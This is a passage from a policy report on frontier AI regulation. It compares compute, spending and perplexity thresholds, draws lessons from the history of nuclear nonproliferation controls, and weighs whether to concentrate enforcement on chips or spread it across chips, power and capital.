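These numbers include models released anywhere, so no single law would cover them all. They may also be too low, because the underlying database includes only notable models and is more likely to miss those well below the frontier. The forecast assumes that computing for AI grows about fourfold a year. If a shortage of capital or chips slowed that growth, fewer models would cross either threshold by 2028.

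A good reason to choose the lower line, though, is that 10²⁵ FLOP would cover models as capable as today's best for longer as the compute needed to train them falls. If methods improve threefold a year, a developer will be able to match today's 10²⁷ FLOP models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP in about two years, and with less than 10²⁵ in about four. At the 60-fold rate that some estimates give for developers catching up, those times shrink to seven months and a little over a year.

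A test of company size could answer much of Sacks's objection without raising the compute threshold. The libertarian Reason Foundation accepts in *California's AI law works by staying narrow* that SB 53's combination of compute and revenue gives the law a clear and narrow scope for now. A developer above 10²⁵ operations but below the size test could owe a short, inexpensive report, while a large one would pay for audits.

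Another option is a threshold that moves with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning found that a rule covering models within a factor of ten of the largest would capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. But a developer might not know how large its rivals' secret runs were, so it couldn't be sure before training whether the rule applied. As the threshold rose, it would also stop covering models with capabilities that were dangerous when they were new. And if a shortage stopped the largest runs from growing, smaller developers would catch up and the number of covered models could jump.

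### Measuring capability

Capability is closer than compute or cost to what lawmakers care about. But a developer usually can't measure it until the model exists, and the developer controls the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that researchers still disagree about how to measure dangerous properties, such as a tendency to deceive, and about what result should cause alarm.

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that their suggested measure, from chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, was perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text.

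A language model reads a passage in small pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

*perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)*

If a model gives the four correct tokens in a short passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, its perplexity is about 2.8. It was roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would score 1.

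The measure has some advantages for a regulator. An official with access to the model can test the model cheaply on text the developer hasn't seen. If more efficient methods make a model better at prediction, its score improves even if its training compute doesn't change. The score also doesn't depend on whether chips, power or capital limited the run.

Developers can also forecast perplexity to some extent. Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, it predicted the model's score on a closely related measure from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. A perplexity threshold might therefore work for planned runs, unlike most capability tests.

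Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

The first and last of these objections are related. Reinforcement learning can improve a model's skills without much improving its text prediction, so a developer held to a perplexity limit could keep making its model more capable by using its computing for reinforcement learning. The limit would then encourage developers to move from the kind of training it measures best to the kind it measures worst.

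Unless officials controlled the test, a developer could easily game it by submitting a version of its model adjusted to predict text badly. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, so their raw scores aren't comparable. For example, a perplexity of 10 on four-character tokens is better than 6 on three-character tokens, because the first works out to 1.78 per character and the second to 1.82.

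Kaplan's objections make perplexity a poor choice as the only limit on capability, but it could still be useful as a warning. If a developer reports modest training compute but its model predicts text it wasn't trained on as well as a model trained with ten times the compute, officials have reason to look for better methods, distillation or unreported compute. To decide whether the model can help someone attack a power grid, they would need to test that ability directly.

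### A combination for changing shortages

Operations are the best basis for deciding which developers a law covers, and lawmakers should count them for the whole company as well as for each run. For example, a developer could have to register if it plans a single run above 10²⁶ FLOP, or if it uses more than 10²⁷ FLOP in a year on its own AI models. The yearly total would include running experiments, generating synthetic data and serving customers. About 79,000 H100s running all year at 40% utilisation would reach the yearly threshold. OpenAI had about 20 times that capacity at the end of 2025.

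Meeting either condition would be enough. The yearly test would cover a company that trains many smaller models or relies heavily on computing after training. It would also make most disputes about what counts as training irrelevant for large developers. The single-run test would cover a newer company with one ambitious project. Officials could check both against chip purchases, electricity use and cloud contracts.

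Changes in the binding input would affect other measures much more.

| Binding input | How developers may respond | Effect on a dollar line | What the two compute tests still count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Run existing chips for longer, or use slower ones | Covers smaller runs as rents rise | All operations on either kind of chip |
| Power | Spread work over more sites or more months | Depends on what electricity adds to rents | All sites and the whole run |
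| Capital | Rent chips cheaply from companies that overbuilt | Misses larger runs as rents fall | The same operations at any price |

Spending would determine only how much is required of developers above a compute threshold. Those that spend little could be required only to register and file a short report, with audits reserved for those that spend more. If chip prices then fell, some companies might escape an audit, but all would stay on the register. Spending would be a better measure for this than revenue because it includes laboratories that rely on investors' money.

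Registered developers would then test their models for specific dangerous capabilities, and the results would determine any stricter duties. Officials would also need the power to designate a model below both compute thresholds, as the European Commission can. That power would matter most when chips limit training, because developers who can't get more computing have the strongest reason to seek better methods or distil stronger models. But officials would usually use it only after someone had noticed what the model could do, which is too late if the developer has already released the weights.

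## What nuclear nonproliferation shows about controlling several inputs

Governments have tried since the 1970s to stop the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling several inputs at once. A country that wants a bomb needs fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. It also needs specialised equipment to make the material, ordinary industrial goods to build the equipment, and usually foreign sellers. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, almost every country without nuclear weapons has promised not to acquire them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check. Some countries got round the controls by using inputs the rules had missed, so this history is useful for designing AI rules.

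### Counting material instead of machines

Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope a uranium bomb needs. Enrichment raises that share by separating uranium-235 from the heavier uranium-238, which is almost identical chemically. A bomb can instead use plutonium, which is made in a reactor and extracted from the used fuel. Producing enriched uranium or plutonium has always been the hardest part of making a bomb, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile*.

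A country can enrich uranium with centrifuges, with electromagnets or by forcing gas through porous barriers. An agency that counted only centrifuges would miss the other methods. But every route to a bomb ends with kilograms of uranium-235 or plutonium, so the IAEA keeps accounts of the material itself. Under its safeguards system, countries declare what they hold and inspectors check the declarations.

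The IAEA plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which somebody might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing.

| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Less enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 |

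The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* recalls a proposal to cut these values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight, to roughly 1 and 3 kilograms. Whichever values are right, they hardly change from year to year, and they're the same for a country short of centrifuges as for one short of reactors. A threshold based on training operations would also be the same whichever input is scarce, but it wouldn't stay as stable over time.

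### The first equipment lists

Material accounts give little warning if a country builds its plants in secret, so exporting countries also watch equipment sales. In 1971 a group of them formed the Zangger Committee, which listed specially designed nuclear goods. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why was the NSG created?*, the buyer of anything on this "trigger list" must promise not to use it for explosives, accept IAEA safeguards and impose the same terms on anyone it resells to.

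The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* explains that the list didn't cover technical know-how and that France had refused to sign the NPT. In 1974, India tested a nuclear device with plutonium that, according to the Arms Control Association, came from a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water. The main suppliers, inside and outside the treaty, responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its 1978 guidelines also called for restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants and the technology behind them, according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*.

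### How Iraq got round the lists

Iraq had joined the NPT, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraqi scientists compared ways of enriching uranium. *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 1997) describes why they chose electromagnetic separation. This method sends a beam of uranium ions through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter ions more sharply, so the two isotopes land in separate containers.

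The United States used electromagnetic isotope separation to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, then declassified much of the technology. Western experts thought the method too inefficient for anyone to use again. It suited Iraq because the main equipment and software weren't on export control lists. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay 1992), written by two of the inspectors who later uncovered the programme, reports that Iraq decided against gas diffusion, another enrichment method, partly because buying the supplies would have attracted attention. Iraq ordered the iron cores for its separation magnets from Europe as rough castings, with specifications chosen to avoid suspicion, and finished them at home.

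Electromagnetic separation uses a lot of electricity, but Iraq had cheap hydroelectric power that often went unused. Its first production plant, Al Tarmiya, had a 175-megawatt substation, and the builders buried the power lines to hide how much electricity the plant used. Iraq used plentiful electricity to make up for equipment it couldn't safely buy, much as a developer with spare power might use slower chips.

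IAEA inspectors missed all this, even though Iraq was developing the separators at Tuwaitha, because safeguards covered only the material that Iraq had declared. The agency could have called for a special inspection of anything undeclared, but according to Davis and Kay, it had never done so anywhere, and there is no record of any treaty member asking for one in Iraq.

The substitute method worked badly. Iraq spent more than $1 billion on enrichment and, before American-led forces bombed the plants in January 1991, had produced about 640 grams of uranium at Tuwaitha, enriched to 7.2% on average, and 685 grams at Al Tarmiya, enriched to about 4%:

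*640 × 0.072 + 685 × 0.04 ≈ 73 grams of uranium-235*

That is 0.3% of the 25 kilograms in a significant quantity, and almost none of it was highly enriched. In their best month, Al Tarmiya's separators produced about 5% of the planned output.

The inspectors first thought Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. Albright later studied Iraq's monthly progress reports and concluded that the plant couldn't have made enough from natural uranium before mid-1993, and would probably have taken at least a year or two longer. He still expected Iraq to solve the technical problems eventually. The export lists had therefore pushed Iraq towards a slow and expensive method, but they would only have delayed it if the invasion of Kuwait hadn't led to war and inspections.

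Iraq also had a centrifuge programme, for which it easily obtained controlled material from Western suppliers. Inspectors found large amounts of this material, including a special steel for rotors. Because these goods were already on the control lists, a longer list would not have kept Iraq from getting them.

### What governments added after Iraq and Khan

In 1992, the suppliers adopted a second list, covering 67 categories of goods, such as machine tools, that have both civilian and nuclear uses. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why were the NSG Part 2 Guidelines created?* explains that Iraq had bought unlisted goods and used them to build listed ones. The suppliers also tightened their terms for goods on the original trigger list. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*, a buyer of those goods now needs safeguards on all its nuclear activities,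 while a buyer of dual-use goods needs them only where it will use the goods.

The Additional Protocol of 1997 dealt with undeclared sites. Countries that accept it give inspectors more access. They also report on the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment, according to NTI's *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021). The protocol is voluntary, and the IAEA (2025) counted 144 countries that had it in force, out of 191 with safeguards agreements.

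The Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023) describes a plan to supply Libya with a plant of 10,000 centrifuges, which needed about a million parts. A factory in Malaysia made many of the parts, and Khan's network shipped them through Dubai. In October 2003, American and Italian authorities removed five containers of parts from the *BBC China*, a ship bound for Libya.

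In 2004, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which, as Heupel explains, requires every member state to criminalize the spread of weapons of mass destruction to non-state actors. That year the Nuclear Suppliers Group also adopted a "catch-all" rule, according to its *The history of the NSG*. Exporters need permission even for unlisted goods if the buyer may intend them for a nuclear explosive. The United States had already set up the Proliferation Security Initiative, an informal arrangement for stopping suspicious shipments. The initiative had made 11 interceptions by mid-2005, according to RUSI's *The nuclear black market*.

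Most of the delay in these reforms came before anyone noticed the problem. Iraq started work on electromagnetic separation in 1982 and inspectors discovered it in 1991, but the suppliers then needed only about a year to agree on the dual-use list. An AI regime that took nine years to discover such a problem would be useless. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year, they would cut it by a factor of almost 20,000 in that time. Even routine reviews were slow by AI standards. The suppliers agreed in 2010 to review both lists and finished in 2013, with 54 amendments.

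### Did the controls work?

At least 31 countries have explored nuclear weapons, 17 have started weapons programmes and ten have acquired deliverable bombs, according to Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* So 14 countries explored weapons without starting a programme, and another seven started one without acquiring a deliverable bomb. These numbers don't show how much export controls contributed.

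The strongest case against giving the controls much credit comes from Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*. Kemp studied the history of centrifuges in 20 countries and concluded that nearly any state could build a basic one without foreign help or controlled materials. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that technology had stopped being a real barrier during the 1970s and 1980s. After that, countries held back mostly because they lacked a motive, and in a few cases because they could not run a research programme. If Kemp is right, the binding constraint changed, and governments spent the following decades adding controls on technology when it no longer limited most countries.

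Montgomery gives outside controls more credit in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*. Khan had stolen an incomplete plan for a complicated centrifuge that its European designers had abandoned. Kemp himself estimates that Pakistan took six years to get its version working, compared with an average of two for simpler home-grown designs. Khan's customers had the same difficulties, and because they all used the same parts, intelligence agencies knew what to look for. The agencies tracked the parts aboard the *BBC China* all the way from the factory.

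The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because they describe different kinds of programme. Kemp shows that a capable country can do without foreign suppliers, while Montgomery examines countries that rely on them. Supply controls seem to delay and expose these countries' programmes, though the effect does not always last. RUSI notes that Iran, for example, has since developed at least ten models of centrifuge.

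Other pressures probably account for more of the countries that never started a weapons programme. Montgomery attributes the early ends of the Japanese, Swedish and Swiss efforts, among others, to weak motives. Gibbons and Herzog, writing for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2023), point to alliances, since a country under American protection has less need of its own bomb. Miller, in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, finds that since the late 1970s sanctions have deterred countries from starting programmes but have failed to halt those already under way. The suppliers' guidelines date from the same period, so timing alone can't separate their effects from those of sanctions.

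### An IAEA and an NPT for AI

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) is the most detailed attempt to copy this regime. It proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, monitor whether countries and companies followed them, and help spread the benefits of AI. A separate Secure Chips Agreement, the counterpart to the NPT, would bar countries from importing advanced chips unless the agency had certified their regulation.

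Belfield would introduce chip monitoring gradually, starting with a registry that gives each chip a unique identity, then adding random audits and later security features on the chip itself. Auditors might also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that didn't respond in time might be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor would learn nothing else about the chip's work.

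AI is clearly easier to control than nuclear technology in one respect, the number of suppliers. Belfield reports that each item on the nuclear dual-use list has six to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. A few governments could therefore control AI supply much more tightly than the nuclear suppliers have ever controlled theirs.

The other parts match less well.

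| Nuclear regime | Closest counterpart in AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Kilograms of fissile material | Training operations | The amount needed for a given capability keeps falling |
| Centrifuges | AI chips | The same chips serve ordinary customers |
| Dual-use machine tools and metals | Generators, transformers and loans | Many more buyers have innocent reasons to want them |
| Finished bomb material | Model weights | Anyone who has the file can copy it |
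| Civilian nuclear technology in return for inspections | Access to chips in return for inspections | The leading countries have less need of the offer |

If fissile material improved as AI methods do, the 25 kilograms of uranium-235 would shrink to about 100 grams in five years, even at a threefold improvement each year. Inspectors would have to search ever smaller workshops. Belfield accepts that the proposals would be much less compelling if better methods, or training spread over many sites, reduced the need for large clusters. Better methods already reduce that need for developers that only want to match an older model, so the proposals suit frontier capabilities much better than older ones.

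Nuclear inspectors can also use enrichment to tell civilian from military material. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to 3.5 to 5%, while weapons-grade uranium is usually at 90% or more, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics*. In contrast, a chip answering customers' questions looks the same as one training a frontier model. An inspector can also weigh uranium long after a centrifuge enriched it, but a finished model contains no reliable record of how many operations were used to train it. AI auditors would therefore need to monitor the chips during training or trust the developer's records.

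Belfield correctly points out that training depends on huge, expensive equipment, in reply to critics of an "IAEA for AI" who often object that software is intangible. But this reply doesn't address the theft of trained models. Inventory checks that would reveal a plutonium theft wouldn't reveal that a model had been copied, because nothing would be missing. A stolen model also works as soon as somebody loads it onto enough chips, whereas Khan's customers struggled for years because stolen plans don't include the designers' experience.

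Private ownership is less of an obstacle, because many nuclear power stations belong to private companies and their governments still have to admit IAEA inspectors. Belfield expects rules for frontier AI to cover only five to ten large companies, which an agency could oversee if their governments agreed.

Getting that agreement is the hardest part. The NPT let five countries keep their bombs while they negotiated towards disarmament, and it promised everyone else access to civilian nuclear technology. The United States doesn't have to accept comprehensive safeguards. An AI agency on the same terms would inspect Brazil but not the United States or China, which have the leading developers.

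It's also unclear what the United States and China would gain from joining. American developers already get most of the world's advanced chips, and Beijing has been restricting imports of the H200 to encourage its own industry. Each might accept inspections to make sure the other wasn't secretly training a more powerful system, but such an agreement would be closer to a Soviet-American arms control treaty than to the NPT. In 2024, Belfield saw considerable agreement among governments about the risks and argued that the first steps had already been taken. One of them was President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked the following year.

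An AI agreement could survive a weak start. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* notes that the NPT at first lacked effective verification and that France and China declined to join. But the NPT had decades to improve, and an AI agreement might not have that long.

### What a designer can borrow

The suppliers' resale condition would transfer well to AI. If a data centre in Malaysia bought chips on condition that inspectors could visit, it would have to impose the same condition on anyone who later bought or rented the chips. The condition would work whether chips were scarce or plentiful, as long as the buyer had no other large supplier.

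It would also depend on suppliers sticking to the terms. In 2008, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation, from the requirement for safeguards on all its nuclear activities. The United States had sought the exemption, and Stewart treats it as a case of geopolitics overriding the rules in *Universalising Non-Proliferation Trade Controls*. Chip exporters could face similar pressure, so a designer shouldn't count on a condition lasting for decades.

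The catch-all rule may be even more useful when legislators don't know whether chips, power or capital will limit training in 2030. A government could require a licence for chips, gas turbines or loans whenever the seller knows that the buyer plans a large training run without registering it. The rule's main weakness is that it's hard to prove what the seller knew. UN inspectors concluded that some manufacturers may not have realised that Iraq was their final customer, although the middlemen certainly did. The Bureau of Industry and Security's due-diligence rule for chip manufacturers partly addresses this problem by putting the burden of proof on them.

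Inspectors should also have the right to visit undeclared sites, and governments should be ready to tell them where to look. At Al Tarmiya, the 175-megawatt substation helped inspectors work out what the plant was for. An AI agency could look for large electricity users that don't appear in its register of chips.

Inspections also work better without warning. Until late June 1991, inspectors in Iraq gave at least six hours' notice of each visit, and Iraq frustrated every one. On the first visit without notice, they caught and photographed about 100 trucks carrying equipment away. A developer can't move a large data centre in six hours, but it can easily stop a training run or remove a few smuggled servers.

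Miller's work on sanctions suggests announcing penalties early. If AI companies respond as governments have, which is uncertain, a penalty announced before a developer buys the chips for a large training run will discourage the run more than one announced afterwards. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, also argues that a civilian nuclear programme makes a secret weapons programme easier to detect and sanctions more costly. A developer with a large legitimate business is in a similar position. If the penalty for hiding one training run is losing access to new chips, OpenAI would risk its whole business, while a start-up with 2,000 smuggled chips would have much less to lose.

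## Deciding whether to concentrate on chips or spread the effort

The nuclear suppliers took more than 30 years to reach the point where they were monitoring bomb material, specialised machines and ordinary industrial goods at the same time. A government that wants AI rules sooner has a limited number of engineers, lawyers and investigators. It can assign most of them to chips, where its powers are strongest, or divide them among chips, power and capital in case something other than chips becomes scarce.

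Most people who argue about whether to concentrate on chips have Chinese developers in mind. The answer may differ for a government's domestic developers, because other inputs may limit them and the government has more powers over them.

### The case for concentrating

Every frontier training run needs AI chips, and officials can reach almost every buyer through TSMC and three memory makers. Power and money, by contrast, can come from thousands of utilities, landowners, banks and funds.

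Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from a company that competes with Chinese developers, makes perhaps the strongest case for concentrating on chips. It argues that talent, data and better methods are each "irrelevant if the compute is insufficient". It says China already has good researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, so American policy can hold it back through chips. It adds that better methods can't fully replace chips, because researchers need a lot of computing power to discover them. Barnett's study of past innovations supports this only in part, since about half of those innovations would have been possible under very strict caps on computing power.

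Concentrating on chips can work even when chips aren't scarce, because a government can make any necessary input the limit on training by restricting it enough. But a cap of 400,000 chips on the developer in the earlier example would let it buy only 40% of what suppliers wanted to sell it, and both the developer and the suppliers would fight the cap.

Concentrating on chips also lets enforcement staff build skill. An investigator who has traced one front company in Singapore will recognise the next one sooner. In *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told Congress that the agency's penalties had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. This is weak evidence of growing skill, because a few large cases can move the total. BIS had imposed a $300 million penalty on the disk-drive maker Seagate in 2023, so 2024 was an unusually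 low baseline.

Other defenders of chip controls include Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that urged Congress to nearly double the agency's budget (Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026)), and Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a Washington think tank. Rostoum calls compute the binding constraint on frontier AI and wants officials to update the controls faster than buyers can find ways around them. Both Rostoum and Anthropic want more than chip controls. Rostoum warns that an electricity shortage could erode the American lead whatever happens to chip supply, and Anthropic also wants measures against distillation.

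### The case for spreading

The simplest reason to spread the effort is that the input limiting training may change. If capital becomes the limit in 2029, a team of chip specialists will be controlling access to chips when developers can't afford to buy more of them.

Relying on one input also gives the other side a clear target. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that developers will get around any single point of control, and calls on the United States and its partners to "govern through layers". In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society says that American strategy may be "overconcentrated on a single dimension". He argues that denying chips to China speeds up its search for replacements and leaves Washington with less to bargain with later, but accepts that some controls could still gain time in a conflict.

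Anthropic replies, correctly, that Beijing started its big chip programmes years before the export controls, but Chinese factories had little reason to buy inferior local machines while they could import better ones. According to the Internet Governance Project, a group at Georgia Tech that opposes the controls, Chinese companies supplied less than 15% of the country's chipmaking equipment before the controls, 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. Since December 2025, factories that want approval for new capacity have had to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers.

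The controls therefore probably sped up replacement, but mostly in the easier steps. Chinese suppliers have made the most visible progress in etching and depositing thin films, and Huawei's output is still falling further behind Nvidia's. So replacement is more a reason to doubt that the chip lever will last through the 2030s than to give it up in 2027.

Both sides also use the small gap between American and Chinese models as evidence. Graylin puts the gap at two to three months, down from 12 to 14, and concludes that denying chips hasn't worked. Anthropic puts it at several months or more and attributes its small size to smuggling, rented chips and distillation. The November 2026 rule on rented chips offers a partial test. If BIS enforces the rule and the gap still doesn't widen over the next two years, Graylin's explanation will look more plausible.

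A regime that relies on one kind of control also depends on the agency that administers it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that four departments and offices, including his own, had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on an export control list. *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026) reports his complaint that the Commerce Department "has the pen". Two days later the department issued the rule on rented chips, which the Bureau of Industry and Security said was written by the Treasury and the National Security Council and issued at their direction. A reluctant agency can therefore delay action for months, but the White House can overrule it.

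Funding can also be a single point of failure. In March 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million that Congress had approved for BIS, or 10.5% of its budget, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*.

### When several barriers work together

Suppose a developer has a 60% chance of getting past each of three checks. If it has to pass all of them and its chances are independent, it succeeds only about 22% of the time:

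*0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.22*

The chances are rarely independent. A front company that can buy chips without arousing suspicion can probably also sign a lease and take out a loan. If whatever gets the developer past the first check always gets it past the others, its chance of passing them all stays at 60%.

The developer must also need everything that the checks control. Every developer needs chips, power and money, but not necessarily everything covered by Chatham House's three layers: thresholds on training compute, limits on how people use finished models, and identity checks on cloud customers. A Chinese company that trains its own model on smuggled chips needs neither an American cloud nor an American model, so two of the layers may never affect it. None of the layers covers power or capital. Chatham House therefore gives a reason to have several rules, but little reason to divide effort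 among chips, power and capital.

The United States cannot ration electricity in Chinese provinces such as Gansu, and Chinese state funds can replace American investors. Spreading the effort against a Chinese developer therefore mostly means closing several routes to the same chips, rather than restricting power or capital.

### An illustrative decision table

The scores below are illustrative. A score of 100 would mean that the regime did everything the government wanted. Nobody has measured real regimes on this scale.

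| Regime | Score if chips bind | Score if power or capital binds |
|---|---|---|
| Chips only | 80 | 20 |
| Effort spread over all three | 45 | 45 |

If *p* is the probability that chips bind, the chip-only regime has an expected score of 80*p* + 20(1 − *p*). It beats the spread regime when:

*p > (45 − 20) ÷ (80 − 20) ≈ 42%*

The rough odds given earlier for American developers fall on both sides of that line.

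| Period | Chance that chips bind | Expected score, chips only | Expected score, spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 60% | 56 | 45 |
| 2028–2029 | 40% | 44 | 45 |
| 2030–2031 | 25% | 35 | 45 |

Averaged over the five years, the chip-only regime scores about 43 and the spread regime 45, which is effectively a tie. An error of 20 percentage points in the odds for 2028 and 2029 would move the chip-only score to anywhere between 32 and 56, so the forecast is too imprecise to decide between the regimes. The chance that chips limit training is probably higher for Chinese developers. If it were 75%, the chip-only regime would score 65.

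The scores matter as much as the odds.

| What changes | Chips only, if chips bind | Chips only, otherwise | Spread | Chips only is better above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 20 | 45 | 42% |
| Chip controls leak more | 60 | 20 | 45 | 63% |
| Officials tighten the limit until chips bind more often | 80 | 40 | 45 | 13% |
| Agencies duplicate each other's work | 80 | 20 | 35 | 25% |
| Allies help with all three inputs | 80 | 20 | 60 | 67% |
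| Conditions on buying chips replace a quantity limit | 70 | 35 | 45 | 29% |

The last row matters most for a government that wants safety tests or inspections. Conditions keep much of their effect when chips are plentiful, but the score still drops because they apply only to new chips. If the score stayed above 45, the chip-only regime would be the better choice at any probability.

Some governments care more about avoiding a bad mistake than about the average result. They can compare regimes by regret, which is how far each falls short of the best regime they could have chosen had they known whether chips, power or capital would limit training.

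| Regime | Regret if chips bind | Regret otherwise | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips only | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Spread | 35 | 35 | 35 |

The spread regime does better on this test, but the test doesn't account for probability. Spreading would still come out ahead if chips were 95% likely to be the limit on training, even though the chip-only regime would then have an expected score of 77.

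The assumption that a regime concentrated on any input would score 80 is also generous. No government can control capital as effectively as chips. If a regime concentrated on power or capital could score only 50, the chip-only regime's largest regret would fall to 30 while the spread regime's stayed at 35, reversing the recommendation in favor of the chip-only regime. The two regimes' largest regrets are equal at a score of 55. A government therefore shouldn't count regret for not using a policy that would never have worked well.

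### What several levers cost

US chip controls show how many resources even one policy tool can require. The table compares the resources BIS has with those the administration requested for fiscal 2027.

| | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 request |
|---|---|---|
| Whole agency | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement unit | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials overseas | 25 | 65 |

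BIS would have 1,077 positions in all, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. Kessler said the existing investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle, and that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger".

The BIS request comes to about $450,000 per enforcement position. If an energy regulator and a financial regulator each hired 100 AI specialists at that cost, it would take $90 million a year, about 0.01% of the roughly $1 trillion a year that companies are spending on AI chips and data centres. But if Congress took that money from the BIS request rather than providing new money, BIS would gain about 170 enforcement positions instead of 370.

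Congress might not fully fund several levers, since it has been reluctant to pay for one. For fiscal 2026, BIS wanted a 59% increase and a Senate committee approved 10.5%, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025). BIS ended up with about 23%. Lawmakers have been more generous since. For fiscal 2027, the House bill provides the full $450 million (House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*) and the Senate's provides $414.2 million (Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*).

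Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress new agents would pay for themselves through fines. The $324 million in penalties for 2025 would cover the cost of the enlarged enforcement unit. But the large settlements came from established companies such as Applied Materials and Cadence. Smuggling networks are much less likely to pay, so an agency that had to justify its budget with fines might neglect them.

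Expertise is harder to get than money. BIS grew from 403 to 585 funded positions between 2013 and 2024, but GAO, Congress's auditor, found that it had no long-term workforce plan. BIS staff also handle tariff investigations. The agency has opened more than a dozen, and its budget request includes $20 million for them. An energy regulator would start with even fewer people who understand AI chips.

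Spreading the effort also makes compliance harder for companies. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, notes that the Commerce Department is emphasising enforcement while talking less with industry, and CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* adds that government training on the rules has slowed. If chips, power and capital were all regulated, a company might have to describe the same cluster to three agencies that measure it differently. The November rule on rented chips starts at a cluster that would draw roughly one megawatt, while the draft grid standards start at 50 megawatts, so a cluster between those sizes could fall under the chip rule but not the grid standards.

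Controlling more inputs also means persuading more partners. For chips, the United States mainly needs cooperation from the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. A rule on capital would need cooperation from the Gulf states and the main financial centres, and a rule on power would need it from every country that hosts large data centres. Chatham House itself says that layered controls work only if allies coordinate them, because developers go where national rules leave gaps.

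Each input that governments regulate brings in its own lobbyists. Citing Reuters, the Internet Governance Project says the memory maker Micron is a driving force behind the MATCH Act, a bill to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. Regulating power and capital too would draw in utilities, turbine makers, property developers and banks. But a single agency is easier for one company to influence. Catalini and Rugaber report that Lutnick has faced scrutiny over a reportedly close relationship with Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November.

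### One strong lever with cheap reporting

A government can assign most of its staff to chip governance and require only reports on power and capital. Data centre operators would report their electricity capacity, and developers would report large computing contracts. A few analysts could compare these figures with chip purchases.

BIS already varies its demands in this way in its chip controls. Under its November rule, qualifying American companies that send chips to their own sites in Malaysia, for instance, only have to report the shipments, so the agency's licensing engineers can focus on riskier buyers.

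Reports don't restrain anybody, so this design helps only modestly when another input binds. Suppose it scores 75 if chips bind, losing some points because the reports take staff time, and 30 if they don't, because officials still know what developers are building. It then beats both pure regimes when the chance that chips bind is between 33% and 67%, a range that includes the estimates for 2027 through 2029.

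### Powers prepared and left unused

A legislature can also pass a law that lets officials attach conditions to power or finance, and leave it unused while chips are what limits training. Agencies would write the forms and definitions in advance and train a small staff.

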